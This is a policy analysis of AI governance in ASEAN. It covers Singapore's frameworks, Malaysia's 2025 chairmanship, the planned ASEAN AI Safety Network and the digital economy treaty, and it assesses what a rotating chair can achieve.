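AI Verify, a Singaporean testing framework and software toolkit, is one of the few direct links between all three sets of guidance. Malaysia's guidelines present it as an example of how organisations can test AI systems against ethical principles. According to the ASEAN Guide, it combines technical tests for explainability, fairness and robustness with process checks, in which a company has to show what it has done about matters such as transparency, security and accountability. The fairness tests look for different outcomes between groups such as men and women. A bank that tested its software this way could present the same results in Singapore and Malaysia, though it would still have to decide how large a difference between groups was acceptable.

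Singapore also influenced ASEAN's guidance on generative AI. The 2024 guide draws on a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote with Aicadium, an AI company. ASEAN took an example of bias from the paper, in which image software depicted an "African worker" in ragged clothes and a "European worker" as wealthy. ASEAN also suggested that governments clarify which duties fall on developers and which on the companies that use their models, and that developers add digital watermarks to AI-generated content.

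In 2024 Singapore published a separate Model Framework for generative AI with nine headings: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (showing where content came from), safety research, and AI for the public good. The nine recommendations in ASEAN's 2025 Expanded Guide follow these headings closely. They cover several matters the first guide barely touched, including how companies should report incidents. The developer of the school chatbot in the AIGE would find more relevant advice there than in either 2024 document from ASEAN or MOSTI.

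In 2026, Singapore released another framework, this one for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It advises companies to limit what an agent can access and to require human approval at important points. The older categories of oversight are less useful for agents, which may take dozens of steps between human decisions. Neither the original ASEAN Guide nor the AIGE covers such systems in detail.

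Malaysia appears to have supplemented the AIGE with the AI Code of Ethics of July 2026 instead of publishing the new version MOSTI had promised. For now, a Malaysian company that wants detailed advice has to look to the Expanded Guide for chatbots and to Singapore for agents.

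## AI governance in ASEAN during Malaysia's 2025 chairmanship

Malaysia's main AI project as ASEAN chair was a regional body, the ASEAN AI Safety Network. ASEAN's leaders agreed to create it in October 2025, but nine months later it had yet to formally launch. Like the ASEAN Guide, it would be voluntary. The one binding agreement from this period that touches on AI is a digital trade treaty, which ASEAN began negotiating before Malaysia's chairmanship and signed after it.

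### The January 2025 meeting in Bangkok

The digital ministers met in Bangkok on 16 and 17 January 2025, two weeks into Malaysia's term. Thailand's digital minister, Prasert Jantararuangtong, chaired the meeting, with Vietnam's Nguyen Manh Hung as vice-chair. Gobind led the Malaysian delegation. Prasert put online fraud and call-centre gangs first in his account of the meeting in VietnamPlus' *ASEAN members agree to build safe digital environment*.

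Gobind argued for consistent digital and cybersecurity standards across ASEAN, especially for AI. According to the Malaysian press statement *ADGMIN 2025* (2025), he reasoned that common standards would let products work across the region and so help members' economies grow. The ASEAN Guide has the same aim, but it is voluntary.

In their joint statement (ASEAN, 2025), the ministers welcomed the Expanded Guide on generative AI and a new Working Group on AI Governance to oversee ASEAN's work on AI, but they did not adopt common AI standards. They invited ASEAN bodies in other fields to explore uses of AI and to coordinate with the senior officials who work under the digital ministers.

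It is less clear when ASEAN approved its Responsible AI Roadmap, which covers 2025 to 2030. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, later said that the digital ministers had approved it in January 2025 along with the Expanded Guide, and described both as practical tools for member states (Kao (2025), in *Special Address, ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). The joint statement mentions neither the roadmap nor the Safety Network, although MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) traces the network to an endorsement at the same meeting. The ministers probably approved more papers in Bangkok than they listed publicly.

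Malaysia deserves little credit for the Expanded Guide. The text was ready about two weeks after Malaysia became chair, so ASEAN must have done most of the drafting in 2024, and the guide's recommendations follow Singapore's framework for generative AI. Malaysia's own contributions in Bangkok were the argument for common standards and the Safety Network project. ASEAN had already addressed AI safety in October 2024, while Laos was chair, when it adopted a leaders' statement with the United States on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

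### From the AI summit to the leaders' declaration

By July 2025, ASEAN's foreign ministers had noted that work on a declaration on the Safety Network was under way, according to The Sun's *ASEAN ministers praise digital progress in 5G, AI and cybersecurity*. Their communiqué also described the Expanded Guide, which the digital ministers had welcomed six months earlier, as unfinished, probably because the drafters reused an old paragraph.

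Malaysia hosted the first ASEAN AI summit in Kuala Lumpur on 12 August, with a contribution from the European Union. The event was separate from the leaders' ASEAN Summit and was useful mainly as publicity for the Network. Kao told the audience that ASEAN was preparing the declaration "under Malaysia's leadership" for the leaders to adopt in October, and looked forward to the Network's formal establishment by early 2026.

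In the speech, Kao also went well beyond the ASEAN Guide's concerns about hiring software and credit scores. Kao warned of AI agents that work without human oversight, and described a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". The ASEAN Guide gives companies no method for addressing the second concern, so there was at least a gap for a new body to fill.

In preparation, the Ministry of Digital ran a feasibility study and consulted the other member states through a centre at MyDIGITAL that belongs to a World Economic Forum network. Malaysia had also listed the Network among the priority economic deliverables for its year as chair.

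ASEAN leaders adopted the *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. In its opening lines, they reaffirm a shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential of Artificial Intelligence" while mitigating its risks (ASEAN, 2025). In January, the digital ministers had used almost the same words to describe the statement with the United States, which suggests that Malaysia built on language its neighbours had already accepted.

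### Plans for the Safety Network

CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* summarises the declaration for civil-society groups. The outline below draws on that summary and on plans described by MyDIGITAL and the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025).

| Matter | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
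| Purpose | Share knowledge, coordinate research, train officials and support safeguards for AI |
| Members | All ASEAN member states may take part; foreign governments, companies, universities and civil-society groups can be partners |
| Secretariat | A permanent office in Malaysia, with a Governing Council of senior ASEAN officials to set its direction |
| Funding | Undecided; the leaders asked ministers to find a sustainable model |
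| Powers | Voluntary and non-binding; no authority over governments or companies |
| Relation to the ASEAN Guide | The guide, the Expanded Guide and the responsible AI roadmap are to steer its work |

The Network would supplement the ASEAN Guide by helping governments apply it. For example, a ministry with few AI specialists might learn from Singapore how to check hiring software for bias. If the software failed the check, the Network could share the result with other members, but only a national authority could order a company to stop using it.

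It is less clear how the Network would differ from the Working Group on AI Governance. The working group already coordinates policy and runs training, and the Network is supposed to support it with expertise and research. The Network could complement the working group by doing technical work that officials have no time for, but will duplicate it if it mostly holds meetings.

The leaders agreed to the Network before anyone had settled how to fund it. They asked the digital ministers to define how it would operate, and Malaysia, as lead proponent, to bring a formal proposal to the next ADGMIN. Deferring these decisions probably made consensus easier, since governments had little reason to object when they had not yet promised money or accepted duties. It also left the most difficult negotiations until after Malaysia's term as chair.

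### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

ASEAN does sometimes make binding rules on digital matters, such as the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a region-wide treaty meant to make digital trade between members easier. Negotiations were already under way when the digital ministers met in Bangkok. In October 2025, ASEAN's economic council issued a statement on the "substantial conclusion" of the negotiations. The Centre for International Law's *CIL ASEAN News Update* (2025) lists this statement among the documents from the Kuala Lumpur summit. The phrase "substantial conclusion" usually means that negotiators have agreed on the main points but not finished the text.

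Member states signed the treaty in November 2026, when the Philippines was chair, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026). Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the treaty had taken several years to negotiate and reflected how differently prepared the members were. Malaysia did not start or finish the talks, but it can fairly claim to have brought them close to an end.

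The treaty's provisions on AI appear modest. According to Kao, the negotiators prioritised cooperation on emerging technologies, including AI, to prepare the way for regulatory frameworks. Governments can fulfil a promise to cooperate without changing their laws, for instance by exchanging research or training each other's officials. The treaty can therefore be binding without requiring anyone to test a high-risk AI system. Companies would still turn to the ASEAN Guide for advice on building or using AI responsibly.

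DEFA may affect AI companies more through its other provisions. In Bangkok, the digital ministers named a regional digital identification initiative as the key measure for implementing the agreement. A bank that uses AI to check customers' identities in both Kuala Lumpur and Singapore might gain more from identity systems that work together than from another set of AI principles.

The expected economic gains help explain why governments accepted binding terms on trade. In August 2025 Kao cited a study suggesting that DEFA could double ASEAN's digital economy in 2030, from US$1 trillion to US$2 trillion. In a July 2026 speech, Kao gave the higher figure as the projection and put the digital economy at just over US$300 billion in 2025. Reaching US$2 trillion would require more than sixfold growth in five years, so the estimate looks very optimistic. Nobody has offered a comparable figure for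 what a country would gain by accepting binding rules on AI safety.

### The Safety Network after Malaysia's term

The digital ministers next met in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026, with Nguyen Manh Hung in the chair. The US-ASEAN Business Council had expected Malaysia to present its proposal there and to open the Network's headquarters soon after the ministers endorsed the proposal. However, the ministers' joint statement, ASEAN (2026), does not record approval of any proposal and mentions no secretariat, council or budget. It describes the leaders' declaration as a sign of strong commitment to making the Network operational, and adds that the Network should complement the working group.

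The day after the meeting, Gobind announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and that the ministers had endorsed the declaration (The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026)), which the leaders had already adopted in October. The Network still needed an agreed structure and a source of funding, and Gobind's statement covered neither.

The ministers took some steps that assume the Network will go ahead. Their 2026 work plan with the World Bank includes collaboration with the "newly established" Network. They also revised the terms of an existing fund for technology projects and renamed it the ASEAN Digital Fund. The fund had already paid for a dialogue on AI between governments and companies, so it could also fund the Network, although the ministers did not link the two.

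The rest of the Hanoi meeting followed ASEAN's usual voluntary approach. The dialogue with companies produced recommendations that each government could choose from according to its priorities and readiness. The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026) on trustworthy AI cites both the ASEAN Guide and the Expanded Guide, so ASEAN also uses the two texts as a reference in its dealings with other countries.

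By July the Network was behind schedule. The secretary-general said in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 that it "will be formally established within this year" (Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*), but mentioned no staff, budget or published work. Malaysian officials may well have been preparing the office by then, but a regulator or company that wanted help with AI safety would have had to find it elsewhere.

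The Philippines, as chair in 2026, chose a different AI topic and proposed a leaders' declaration and action plan on how AI could help small businesses grow, for adoption at the November summit. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in June that Singapore would build on this work when it became chair (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). She also wants to bring the region's approaches to AI governance closer together (Goh, 2026, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*).

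Malaysia has continued to press for AI safeguards since its chairmanship ended. In Manila in November 2026, Anwar said that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops or how governments regulate it (The Star, *Stronger AI safeguards needed*, 2026). Malaysia also called for ASEAN and China to work together on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026).

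### What a one-year chair can achieve

Official assessments of Malaysia's year as chair are generous. Kao commended Malaysia's leadership, and MyDIGITAL called the Network "a key legacy" of the chairmanship. Neither source is neutral, since Kao was speaking as a guest of the Malaysian government and MyDIGITAL helped design the Network.

The results so far mostly support a more sceptical view that a chair who works by consensus can set topics but not rules. Malaysia took the Network from a project to a leaders' declaration in nine months, which is quick for ASEAN. But the declaration creates no binding duties, and the consistent AI standards that Gobind asked for in January 2025 did not follow. Malaysia could not have imposed these on other members, and once its term ended, it also had to compete for attention with the next chair's priorities.

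The best argument for Malaysia's position is that an institution can be useful for years without making any rules. ASEAN has an encouraging example in cybersecurity, where Malaysia coordinates work on a regional computer emergency response team that helps members warn each other about attacks, so that others can stop the same attack. Its taskforce first met in August 2024, before Malaysia became chair. By May 2025 every member state and the ASEAN Secretariat had joined its information-sharing platform, and the work continued after Malaysia's term.

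The Safety Network could become useful in a similar way, but it would need specialists, a regular budget and a task that members care about, such as testing chatbots in Southeast Asian languages. Malaysia could provide some of this, perhaps with help from its new AI Safety Institute, but other governments might then see the Network as a Malaysian office and feel little need to contribute. Until the Network has its own resources, the claim that it will outlast Malaysia's chairmanship remains uncertain.

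The digital ministers are due to meet again in Brunei in January 2027, as Singapore takes over as ASEAN chair. Singapore's plan to align the region's approaches to AI would give the Network a clear purpose, if the ministers can agree on who will fund it.
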